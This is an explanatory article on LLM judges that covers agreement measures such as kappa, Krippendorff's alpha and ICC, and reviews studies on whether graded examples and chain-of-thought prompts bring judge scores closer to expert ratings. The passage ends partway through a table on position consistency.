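# Graded examples and chain-of-thought prompts for LLM judges: when they bring scores closer to expert ratings

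## What is an LLM judge, and how is its agreement with experts measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, classify or compare pieces of work, usually the outputs of other language models. Developers use LLM judges to rank models, check products, and grade long answers that have no single correct wording. Human grading is slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, tend to give low scores to good answers that use different words. LLM judges became common after MT-Bench, a 2023 study that compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with people's preferences.

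An LLM judge's verdicts are useful only if they come close to those of a qualified expert, such as a dietitian for dietary advice or a lawyer for a legal memo. Adding graded examples or a chain-of-thought prompt to the judge's instructions might bring them closer. Graded examples are pieces of work shown with the scores that people gave them. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the judge writes out some reasoning before giving its verdict. Both are easy to try because neither requires retraining the model. Their effect varies with the model, the task and the form of the judgment, and its apparent size also depends a good deal on which measure of agreement a researcher uses.

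### The judge's task

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one item at a time on a scale, such as 1 to 5. The simplest scale is pass or fail, and many evaluations now grade a long answer by giving a pass or fail on each criterion in a rubric (written criteria that say what each score requires). In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. A pairwise judge doesn't have to decide what a 3 or a 4 means, but the order of the answers can affect its choice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs in both orders and measured how far the win rate of one position was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

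Suppose a science teacher wants a judge to score pupils' answers from 1 to 5. A plain prompt could read:

> Score the pupil's answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (fully correct). Reply with the number only. The question was "Why is summer warmer than winter?" The pupil wrote, "Because the Earth is tilted, so the sunlight hits us more directly."

With two graded examples, the prompt becomes:

> Score the pupil's answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (fully correct). Reply with the number only. The question was "Why is summer warmer than winter?" A teacher gave a 1 to "Because the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer" and a 5 to "The tilt of the Earth gives us more direct sunlight and longer days." Now score this answer: "Because the Earth is tilted, so the sunlight hits us more directly."

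With an instruction to reason first, and no examples, it becomes:

> Score the pupil's answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (fully correct). First write down what the answer gets right and what it gets wrong or leaves out. Then give the score on the last line. The question was "Why is summer warmer than winter?" The pupil wrote, "Because the Earth is tilted, so the sunlight hits us more directly."

The plain prompt doesn't show whether this teacher expects pupils to mention longer days. The example with a 5 provides a hint. The reasoning prompt doesn't, but it makes the model list omissions before giving a score. Researchers call the plain version zero-shot, a version with a handful of graded examples few-shot, and one with dozens or hundreds many-shot. A prompt can include both graded examples and a request for reasoning.

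Small changes in format can change a judge's verdicts, which makes it hard to compare such prompts fairly. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), the same judge answered the same 500 items twice, once giving its verdict in a structured data format and once as a bare token, with everything else held fixed. The two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of the items. An instruction to reason first always changes the output format too, so an experiment on reasoning has to rule out the new format as the cause of any difference in the verdicts.

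### Percent agreement and kappa

The obvious measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which judge and expert give the same verdict. Take 100 items that each of them passes or fails:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 70 + 10 = 80 items, or 80%. That is only 5 percentage points above the 75% agreement a judge would have reached by passing every item without reading it.

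Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own pass rate but handed out verdicts at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here both would pass an item by chance with probability 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375, and both would fail it with probability 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375, so pₑ = 0.675. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance; the judge that passes everything gets exactly 0. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", so this judge falls a little short of moderate.

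The table also shows that the judge passed 15 of the 25 items the expert failed, which can't be seen from either number. This tendency to wrongly pass or overrate work is called leniency, and it matters more than the overall rate if the judge is meant to catch bad answers.

When nearly all items belong to one class, chance agreement is high and kappa falls, even if the raters seldom disagree. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Had judge and expert each passed half of the 100 items, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60 instead of 0.38. For this reason Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms. An LLM judge's kappa can also differ widely between datasets. In the experiments of Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6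 reached a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. It is therefore safest to compare two prompts on the same items, with the same expert labels. Those labels should also be held out, meaning that nobody put them into the prompt or used them to tune it.

Many studies still report raw percentage agreement, which can make a judge look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published work, found 13 studies that reported raw agreement with experts, ranging from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. Without the pass rates, readers can't tell how much of that agreement is due to chance. Norman and colleagues found that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. MT-Bench has three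 possible labels (first answer, second answer, tie), and if they were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the 85% figure leaves out the items that people called ties.

Sampling error also means that a hundred labels give only a rough estimate of a judge's quality. For the kappa of 0.38 in the example, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.63.

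### Scores on a scale

On a five-point scale, a judge that gives 4 where the expert gave 5 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives 1. Plain kappa treats the two mistakes alike. Quadratic weighted kappa charges each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A miss by two points thus costs four times as much as a miss by one.

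Like Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it has versions for unordered categories, ranks and numerical scores. Alpha's chance term is based on all raters' scores pooled together, while kappa's uses each rater's own distribution of scores. For the table above, alpha is also 0.38.

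Many studies report a correlation instead. Pearson's r, for judge scores x and expert scores y with means x̄ and ȳ, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman's correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks. Both measure whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Mean absolute error, the average of |x − y|, measures how far apart the scores typically are, in points on the scale.

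The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from medical measurement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it by splitting each score into a general mean, a part due to the item, a constant bias of the rater, and noise. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the items:

ICC = σ²(items) / [σ²(items) + σ²(rater bias) + σ²(noise)]

This is the absolute-agreement version of the ICC. The consistency version leaves rater bias out of the denominator, so it doesn't penalize a rater who is always too strict or too generous by the same amount. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when bias is present, because the difference between them reveals it. Geijer and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 30 varied items and three raters for calculating the ICC.

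These measures can differ widely when a judge always scores one point too high. For example, an expert might score 100 answers, giving 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 25 answers each, while the judge scores every answer one point higher.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 point |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |
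| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.72 |

This judge ranks the answers perfectly but gives every one the wrong score, which matters to someone who needs to know which answers deserve a 3. Many people would read its quadratic weighted kappa of 0.71 as substantial agreement, although the two raters never gave the same score. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several of these measures side by side. It also reports a plain kappa for pass/fail decisions, because a judge can follow the experts' grades closely and still disagree with them about who passes.

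Graded examples could plausibly correct the constant offset, since they show what scores people give. A study that reported only correlation would not show this improvement.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested how often correlation misleads in practice. Han and colleagues had 54 language models score 1,994 answers by comparing each with a reference answer known to be correct. Three people had scored every item as 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average of the human scores, and 36 did. Han and colleagues then grouped each judge with the three people, computed kappa for every pair, and checked whether the judge's average kappa fell within one standard deviation of the human average. Twenty-three judges fell within that range and another four were above it, so 27 passed both tests.

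Nine judges therefore correlated well with people but still failed on kappa. One of them, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73, compared with a kappa of 0.80 between the people. The exact cutoff is not very reliable, because three people yield only three kappas from which to estimate a standard deviation, and one model passed with a kappa of 0.753 while another failed with 0.754. The task was also fairly easy, because the prompt included the correct answer.

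### The human reference level

A kappa of 0.60 might be poor or excellent, depending on the human reference level, which is how closely qualified people agree with one another on the same items. If two experts reach only 0.60 with each other, it isn't reasonable to expect a judge to reach 0.90 with either of them.

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between LLM judges and experts in law and finance. Professionals in both fields wrote realistic questions and detailed rubrics. For 101 of these questions, two experts and several candidate judges then decided whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each rubric criterion.

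| Rater | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Two of the three judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. These two judges scored higher than the experts on that measure but lower on macro F1, an accuracy score that gives the two verdicts equal weight, so the result doesn't show that they are better than the experts. The result also comes from a setting where experts had already written down what to look for. The judges only had to decide whether a given point was present, which takes much less legal or financial knowledge than deciding what a good answer should contain.

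A judge's measured agreement also depends on what it is compared with. Many studies average several experts' ratings and compare the judge with that average. Averaging cancels some of each person's noise, so the average is easier to agree with than any one expert. If the items and the noise contribute equal variance and no rater is biased, a single rater has an ICC of 0.50, while the mean of two raters has an ICC of 0.67. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated how far a response endorsed the user's view. They agreed with each other with a kappa of only 0.40, while two LLM judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' mean. The paper rightly warns against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts. The confidence interval around the experts' 0.40 was also very wide, from 0.04 to 0.64.

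A fairer design measures the judge's agreement with each person separately and compares it with how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, a judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Using more raters gives a range of human agreement instead of a single figure. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses five experts, who form ten pairs, and compares the judge's kappa with the range of the ten pairwise kappas.

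### Why experts are a separate target

Much of the human data behind LLM judges comes from crowd workers, people recruited online and paid by the task, usually with no training in the subject. They seem to apply different standards from experts, rather than the same standards less consistently. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports agreement on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that both groups scored. Crowd workers agreed among themselves with an alpha of around 0.5, and the experts' alpha ranged from 0.40 for relevance to 0.80 for factual consistency, but the alpha between the two groups never exceeded 0.25. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy, perhaps because they gave speakers credit for good intentions.

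A judge can therefore agree well with "humans" but poorly with experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues tested this in dietetics and mental health in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). They wrote 25 questions for each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answer to each dietetics question, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. GPT-4 was the LLM judge.

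| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts, plain prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Judge and experts, judge told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people, plain prompt | 80% | 80% |

If there are two options and each wins equally often, chance agreement is about 50%. On that assumption, the plain judge's kappa with the experts would be 0.28 in dietetics and 0.20 in mental health, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 among the experts. These gaps are wider than the gaps in percentage agreement.

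The written explanations show some of the reasons the judge and the experts disagreed. The judge tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts preferred short answers that a client could take in. The experts also caught harmful advice that the judge missed. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that told a person what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms.

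GPT-4 is an old model, so these numbers are not a guide to current judges. They also rest on 25 verdicts per field, so one changed verdict could move the agreement rate by up to four percentage points, which is the entire gain from telling the judge to act as an expert. However, the more recent *Whose Gold?* also found closer agreement with lay opinion. All three judges it tested agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by five to seven percentage points.

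Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the cause is training, because developers tune models on preferences that come mostly from lay people. *Whose Gold?* raises the same possibility for models with downloadable weights, but neither study tested it. If the suspicion is right, a judge with a plain prompt agrees more with lay people than with specialists. Examples graded by specialists would then give it information about their standards that its training mostly lacked, while an instruction to reason would add no such information.

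## Do examples and reasoning raise agreement on average?

Averaged over many tasks, neither examples nor reasoning raises agreement much. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), the widest recent comparison, ran 18 models on 20 human-labelled datasets: 12 of text, five of images, two of audio and one of video. The tasks range from spotting irony to choosing the more natural of two synthetic voices. Few of the models accept every kind of input, so the comparison covers 201 judge-dataset pairs.

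Every prompt contained the task's definition and the guidelines for human annotators. The few-shot prompt added five randomly chosen graded examples, and the chain-of-thought prompt called for a moderate amount of reasoning before the verdict. Omar and colleagues also took a majority vote over the zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought verdicts.

### Replacing one person on a panel

The study's measure is a pass or fail for each judge on each dataset. Suppose three people label every item, and a judge takes the place of one of them. If the panel still agrees about as well as before, the judge is an acceptable substitute. The test works as follows:

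1. Draw a random sample of the dataset's items, as many as the dataset holds, with repeats allowed.
2. For each item, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Copy this panel, and in the copy replace one of the three labels with the judge's.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, and add a margin equal to 10% of the human disagreement (one minus the human alpha).
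6. Repeat all this 300 times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

The repeated sampling shows how much the outcome depends on which items are in the dataset. The margin allows for a small loss in agreement, since an LLM judge is much cheaper than a person. It shrinks as people agree more, which makes the test stricter. If three people reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56. If they reach 0.90, the margin is 0.01 and the panel has to stay above 0.89.

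Omar and colleagues chose the 10% figure using simulated data, where they knew the right answers. With 200 items, simulated judges that made fewer errors than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and those that made more errors passed less than 5% of the time. They also checked 45 combinations of model and prompt on one of the real datasets, a set of small photographs with known answers. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

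Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with one another. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random passed between 62% and 92% of the time when human alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, but five of their own datasets, which contain 39 of the 201 pairs, fall below that.

The test also compares the judge with a typical member of the panel. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel with a large group and a small group who held different views. A judge that followed the small group rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than the people did. So on a panel of many lay people and a few specialists, a judge that sided with the specialists would probably fail.

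### Pass rates by prompt and by model

| Prompt | Pairs that passed (of 201) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75 | 37.3% |
| Few-shot, five examples | 71 | 35.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 71 | 35.3% |
| Majority vote over the three | 83 | 41.3% |
| Best prompt for each pair | 95 | 47.3% |

Adding examples or reasoning led to four fewer passes out of 201, which is too small a drop to call either one harmful. The majority vote did better than any single prompt, though it needs three verdicts for each item.

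The last row counts every pair that passed with at least one prompt, including, for models with downloadable weights, a fifth prompt that an automatic optimiser wrote. Twenty pairs failed with the plain prompt and passed with another, so the best prompt differs from case to case. However, the 47.3% is somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of four or five prompts on the same labels sometimes means choosing one that passed by chance. Only held-out labels could show how often that happened here.

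The results also differ by model. This table gives the share of datasets on which each of eight judges passed:

| Judge | Datasets | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 65% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20 | 55% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 | 50% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 41% | 41% | 35% | 41% |
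| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 41% | 29% | 29% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 29% | 24% | 29% | 41% |
| Qwen3 14B | 12 | 42% | 33% | 33% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Examples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 65% to 80%, a gain of three datasets out of 20, and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 41% to 29%, a loss of two out of 17. With so few datasets, these changes are not a strong reason to give examples to Gemini and withhold them from Luna.

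Averaged over each model's datasets, examples raised the mixed panel's alpha by about 0.03 for Gemini and about 0.02 for Luna. Luna's pass rate fell even though its agreement with people rose slightly, because its losses were on datasets where it had only just been passing. The two models' pass counts moved in opposite directions, but this is weak evidence that they respond to examples in opposite ways.

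### What the pass rate hides

Among the text datasets, examples raised agreement most on average in Loneliness, where three people rated the intensity of loneliness in a text on a five-point scale. The three agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90. Examples raised the mixed panel's alpha for all 11 judges, by between 0.07 and 0.27. With GPT-5.6 Terra on the panel, for instance, it rose from 0.32 to 0.59. No judge passed with or without examples, because the passing threshold was 0.89. Asking for reasoning raised alpha on the same dataset by only about 0.01 on average.

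The pass rate can also hide gains when every judge already passes. On a set of restaurant reviews, the mixed panel reached between 0.73 and 0.80 with every judge and prompt, while people alone reached 0.72. All 11 judges passed with the chain-of-thought prompt, so a better prompt could not raise the pass rate.

Average alphas give a slightly more favorable result than the pass rates. Over the 132 text pairs, examples raised the mixed panel's alpha by about 0.02 and reasoning raised it by about 0.01. The judge's own improvement is larger than these gains because two of the panel's three labels are still human. The Loneliness dataset accounts for more than half of the total gain from examples. Without it, the average gain from examples is also about 0.01.

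The average combines a few large effects with many small positive and negative ones. On hate speech, examples raised alpha by 0.08 to 0.16 for all six models with downloadable weights, but hardly changed it for the five from Google and OpenAI. The Google and OpenAI models had less to gain because their alpha was already 0.41 to 0.50 with the plain prompt, compared with 0.25 to 0.38 for the others. Reasoning helped most on Scruples, a set of moral judgments about everyday stories, where it raised alpha by about 0.05 on average. Here too, nearly all of the gain came from the smaller models.

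This study can't settle whether examples help more when the labels come from experts, because Omar and colleagues don't sort their datasets by who labelled them, and many of the labels seem to come from ordinary annotators. The hate-speech data, for example, has 7,912 annotators. Experts did label Flickr8k-Expert, rating how well captions describe photographs. They probably also labelled the news summaries in SummEval, since the same three people scored every summary.

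Examples raised alpha for seven of the 10 judges on the captions and lowered it for two. But on the summaries, examples lowered alpha for eight of the 11 judges, including all five models from Google and OpenAI.

The choice of examples may explain part of the weak result. Five random examples may miss some scores on the scale or all of the hard cases, though increasing the number to 15 changed few of the verdicts. The dataset matters far more than the examples or the prompt. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on Loneliness, whichever prompt it used.

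### Fuller prompts for reasoning models

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested three levels of prompt detail on 10 reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The base prompt gave only the task and the scale. The short prompt added fuller instructions and a few examples. The long prompt added a description of what each score means, a set of scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

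The judges rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Crowd workers had rated the same sentences from 1 to 7, with ten raters per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the examples from a separate pool of sentences, favouring clear cases on which the raters agreed. Each judge used four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100.

| Krippendorff's alpha with the human ratings | Base prompt | Short prompt | Long prompt |
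|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.941 |

For sentiment, alpha stayed between 0.963 and 0.964 at all three levels. The judges' scores were already so close to the human average that no prompt could have raised alpha much.

The long prompt helped on toxicity, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the examples. The short prompt already contained examples, and it brought only 0.006 of the total gain of 0.031. The rest came with the long prompt, which added more examples at the same time as the score descriptions, the principles and the procedure, so their effects can't be separated.

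Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute most of the improvement to one awkward scale, which runs from −3 to 3. On that scale, the judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the 1-to-7 scale, probably because 0 looks like "neutral". A judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 to mean no toxicity has chosen the middle of the scale, which converts to a 4 out of 7. The long prompt defines each number, which removes much of the confusion. If they are right, the long prompt mostly repaired a badly chosen scale, and a developer could get much of the same benefit by choosing a better one.

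In a second experiment, the judges saw 600 difficult exam questions, each with the correct answer and an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether Gemini's was right. Their accuracy averaged 96.5%, and more detail in the prompt barely changed it. The detail did change the kind of mistake they made. Wrong answers that the judges marked as right made up 81.3% of errors with the base prompt and 52.4% with the long prompt, and this share fell for nine of the ten models.

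The shift is small in absolute terms. An accuracy of 96.5% means about 21 errors in 600 items. About 17 of those would be false passes with the base prompt and about 11 with the long one, while false fails would rise from about four to ten. A developer who wants to catch wrong answers might well accept the extra false fails. Vaugrante and Hagendorff generally recommend minimal prompts, but that advice is sensible only for people who consider false passes and false fails equally bad.

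The labels in this experiment are also less reliable than they look. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort gave the same verdict on an item, that verdict became the correct label. People decided the labels for only the remaining 47 items. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges therefore counted as correct, so the 96.5% partly measures how well the judges agree with one another.

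The choice of model mattered more than the prompt here. Switching models changed accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points, while changing the prompt's level of detail changed it by 0.4. The share of errors that were false passes changed by an average of 23 points when the model changed and 18 points when the level of detail did. Averaging the ratings of three different judge models cut the average deviation from the human scores by more than a third. This fits with the success of majority voting in the experiments of Omar and colleagues, although they combined prompts rather than models.

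### Older models and expert labels

The two studies from 2026 test recent models but use mostly non-expert labels. The broadest comparison with many expert labels is *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 labelled items. Bavaresco and colleagues presented the finished study at a conference in July 2025, but its models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024.

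Thirteen of the 20 datasets have expert labels. These include grammar judgments by linguists, translation ratings by professional translators, and verdicts on whether a chain of reasoning is sound. Four have labels from non-experts: two sets of news summaries and two of conversations. SummEval and a set of chatbot safety ratings called DICES have both.

The plain prompt used the instructions given to the human raters, where available, and told the model not to explain its answer. The chain-of-thought prompt replaced the instruction not to explain with "Let's think step by step" and a fixed format for the final verdict. Nine of the 11 models were tested with both prompts. The table shows results for the two strongest open and closed models among them, using Cohen's kappa (κ) for categories and Spearman's correlation (ρ) for graded scores.

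| Task | Labels from | Measure | GPT-4o, plain → reasoning | Llama 3.1 70B, plain → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction, ordinary cases | Experts | κ | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.86 |
| The same, with deceptive wrong answers | Experts | κ | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.46 → 0.92 |
| Toxic or manipulative user prompts | Experts | κ | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.41 → 0.37 |
| Quality of a chain of reasoning, categories | Experts | κ | 0.33 → 0.00 | 0.39 → 0.20 |
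| Quality of a chain of reasoning, graded | Experts | ρ | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | Experts | κ | −0.20 → −0.30 | −0.13 → −0.26 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Non-experts | κ | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| Quality of news summaries | Non-experts | ρ | 0.59 → 0.57 | 0.59 → 0.53 |
| Plausible replies in phone calls | Non-experts | ρ | 0.66 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.48 |

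Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that reasoning does not consistently raise agreement, and the table supports this. Changes in agreement are small and mostly negative with non-expert labels, while those with expert labels are larger and include both increases and decreases.

Reasoning helped most on pairs where the wrong answer was designed to fool an LLM judge, doubling Llama's kappa from 0.46 to 0.92. This gain required a capable model, since five of the six smaller models tested on the same pairs with both prompts did worse when they reasoned. Llama 3.1 8B's kappa fell from −0.18 to −0.30, which means it chose the deceptive answers more often with reasoning.

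The losses on chains of reasoning are odd because they appear only in the categories. The experts also gave the same chains graded scores, and reasoning did not change agreement with those. On one of the four sets of chains, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.16 to −0.29. Random errors would move kappa toward zero, so a clearly negative value suggests that the model, or the program that extracted its verdict, mixed up what the categories meant. Some of the apparent harm may therefore come from the new answer format rather than the reasoning.

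Every model also matched the non-experts' graded scores better than the experts'. But experts and non-experts mostly labelled different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap.

Bavaresco and colleagues tested graded examples on a much smaller scale, with three models and three datasets that the models had found hard. Experts or professional and semi-professional translators had labelled all three datasets. For translation from English into German, four examples raised the correlation from 0.08 to 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.14 to 0.20 for the 70B version, and from 0.17 to 0.20 for Mixtral 8x7B. For Chinese into English, the correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.15 for the smallest model and barely changed for the other two. In both translation directions, examples mainly brought the weakest judge up to the level of the others, which was still poor.

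Asking the same small model for reasoning raised its agreement almost as much as the examples did, to 0.18 and 0.13. A request for reasoning gives a judge no information about the translators' standards, so the examples may have helped this model for a reason other than showing those standards, such as making the task clearer.

On the DICES safety ratings, adding six examples to the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 70B's agreement from −0.13 to −0.22 and raised Mixtral's from −0.11 to −0.01. Rewording the instructions without adding examples lowered Llama's agreement even more, to −0.36. When a study tests only one wording of each kind of prompt, it is easy to mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the examples.

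## What does a judge learn from graded examples?

If a science teacher adds a few graded answers to a judge's prompt, those answers contain at least four kinds of information. Written instructions could supply some of it just as well.

| Kind of information | What an example might show | Could an instruction supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | The verdict is a single digit | Yes, fully |
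| How often each score is used | Most answers get a 3 or a 4 | Yes, if someone has counted |
| The boundary between adjacent scores | An answer that leaves out longer days gets a 4, not a 5 | Only if the teacher can state the rule |
| What experts treat as a serious fault | One dangerous error earns a 1, however good the rest is | Yes, if the experts can list the faults in advance |

The last two rows are the best reason to use experts' examples. A teacher can often tell a 3 from a 4 without being able to state the rule. Examples are a poor way to show how often each score occurs, because a prompt with one example per score makes a rare 1 look as common as a 4.

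### Labels, definitions and format

On familiar tasks, it makes little difference whether the labels in the examples are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 12 language models 16 examples each of tasks such as classifying sentiment, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and random labels were still usually better than no examples. Performance fell further when the example texts were swapped for unrelated sentences (3 to 16 points in most setups) or when the labels were random English words (5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly).

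The models therefore seem to have used the examples mainly to learn which labels were possible and what kind of text to expect. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) similarly reports that shuffling the labels didn't change how often models that accept audio answered in the right format. A modern judge can get the possible labels and the kind of text from its instructions. That may be one reason examples added so little in the experiments of Omar and colleagues, whose prompts already contained a task definition and the annotators' guidelines.

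However, these models could do without correct labels because they had already learned to distinguish positive from negative sentiment. A judge hasn't learned in advance how a particular dietitian scores answers, and it can't learn this from random labels.

Newer experiments also show a larger role for the labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), eight correctly labelled examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over eight tasks from 69.5% to 79.3%, and reversed labels lowered it. Even so, the model never adopted the reversed meanings. It seems hard to teach a small model with a few examples that "positive" means negative.

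Experts' standards are rarely that perverse, and examples can shift a model between categories that are closer in meaning. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this on political texts, including reports of violence in Pakistan. They gave models written definitions of the categories, the labelled examples most similar to each text, or both. This table shows weighted F1, an accuracy score that counts each category by its size, for the reports of violence:

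| Prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.449 | 0.591 |
| Definitions | 0.548 | 0.704 |
| Examples | 0.778 | 0.805 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.774 | 0.806 |

Mishra and colleagues then swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the examples but left the definitions correct. Mistral's score fell from 0.774 to 0.455. With the same swapped labels and no definitions, it was 0.407, so the definitions only slightly reduced the effect of the wrong labels. A developer who revises a rubric but keeps the old examples may therefore get a judge that still follows the old rubric.

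Examples don't always add more than definitions. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on five sets of toxic or hateful comments. Average accuracy was 80.3% with the plain prompt, 82.0% with a definition, 81.5% with four examples and 81.6% with both. They chose their examples at random, while Mishra and colleagues used examples that closely resembled the text being judged, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results.

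Casanova and colleagues also found that adding instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of the errors made with the plain prompt. Since about 20% of the verdicts with that prompt were wrong, those corrections alone would have raised accuracy by about seven points. Accuracy rose by at most two points, so the additions must also have made many correct verdicts wrong.

If an expert can write down what a good answer contains, the judge may not need graded examples. In *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025), rubrics that named the concepts each answer needed helped GPT-4o-mini more than up to five examples per label did. Vaguer rubrics did no better than two examples per label. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) found that examples without a rubric made grading in a bioinformatics course too lenient, and that using both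 worked best.

### Steadier but no more accurate

An early experiment with GPT-4 shows that examples can make a judge more consistent without bringing its verdicts closer to people's. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-3.5 twice on each of 80 questions to produce pairs of similar answers. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and a verdict counted as consistent if changing the order didn't change it.

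They then added three examples to the prompt: one where the first answer was better, one where the second was better, and a tie.

| Judge | Prompt | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
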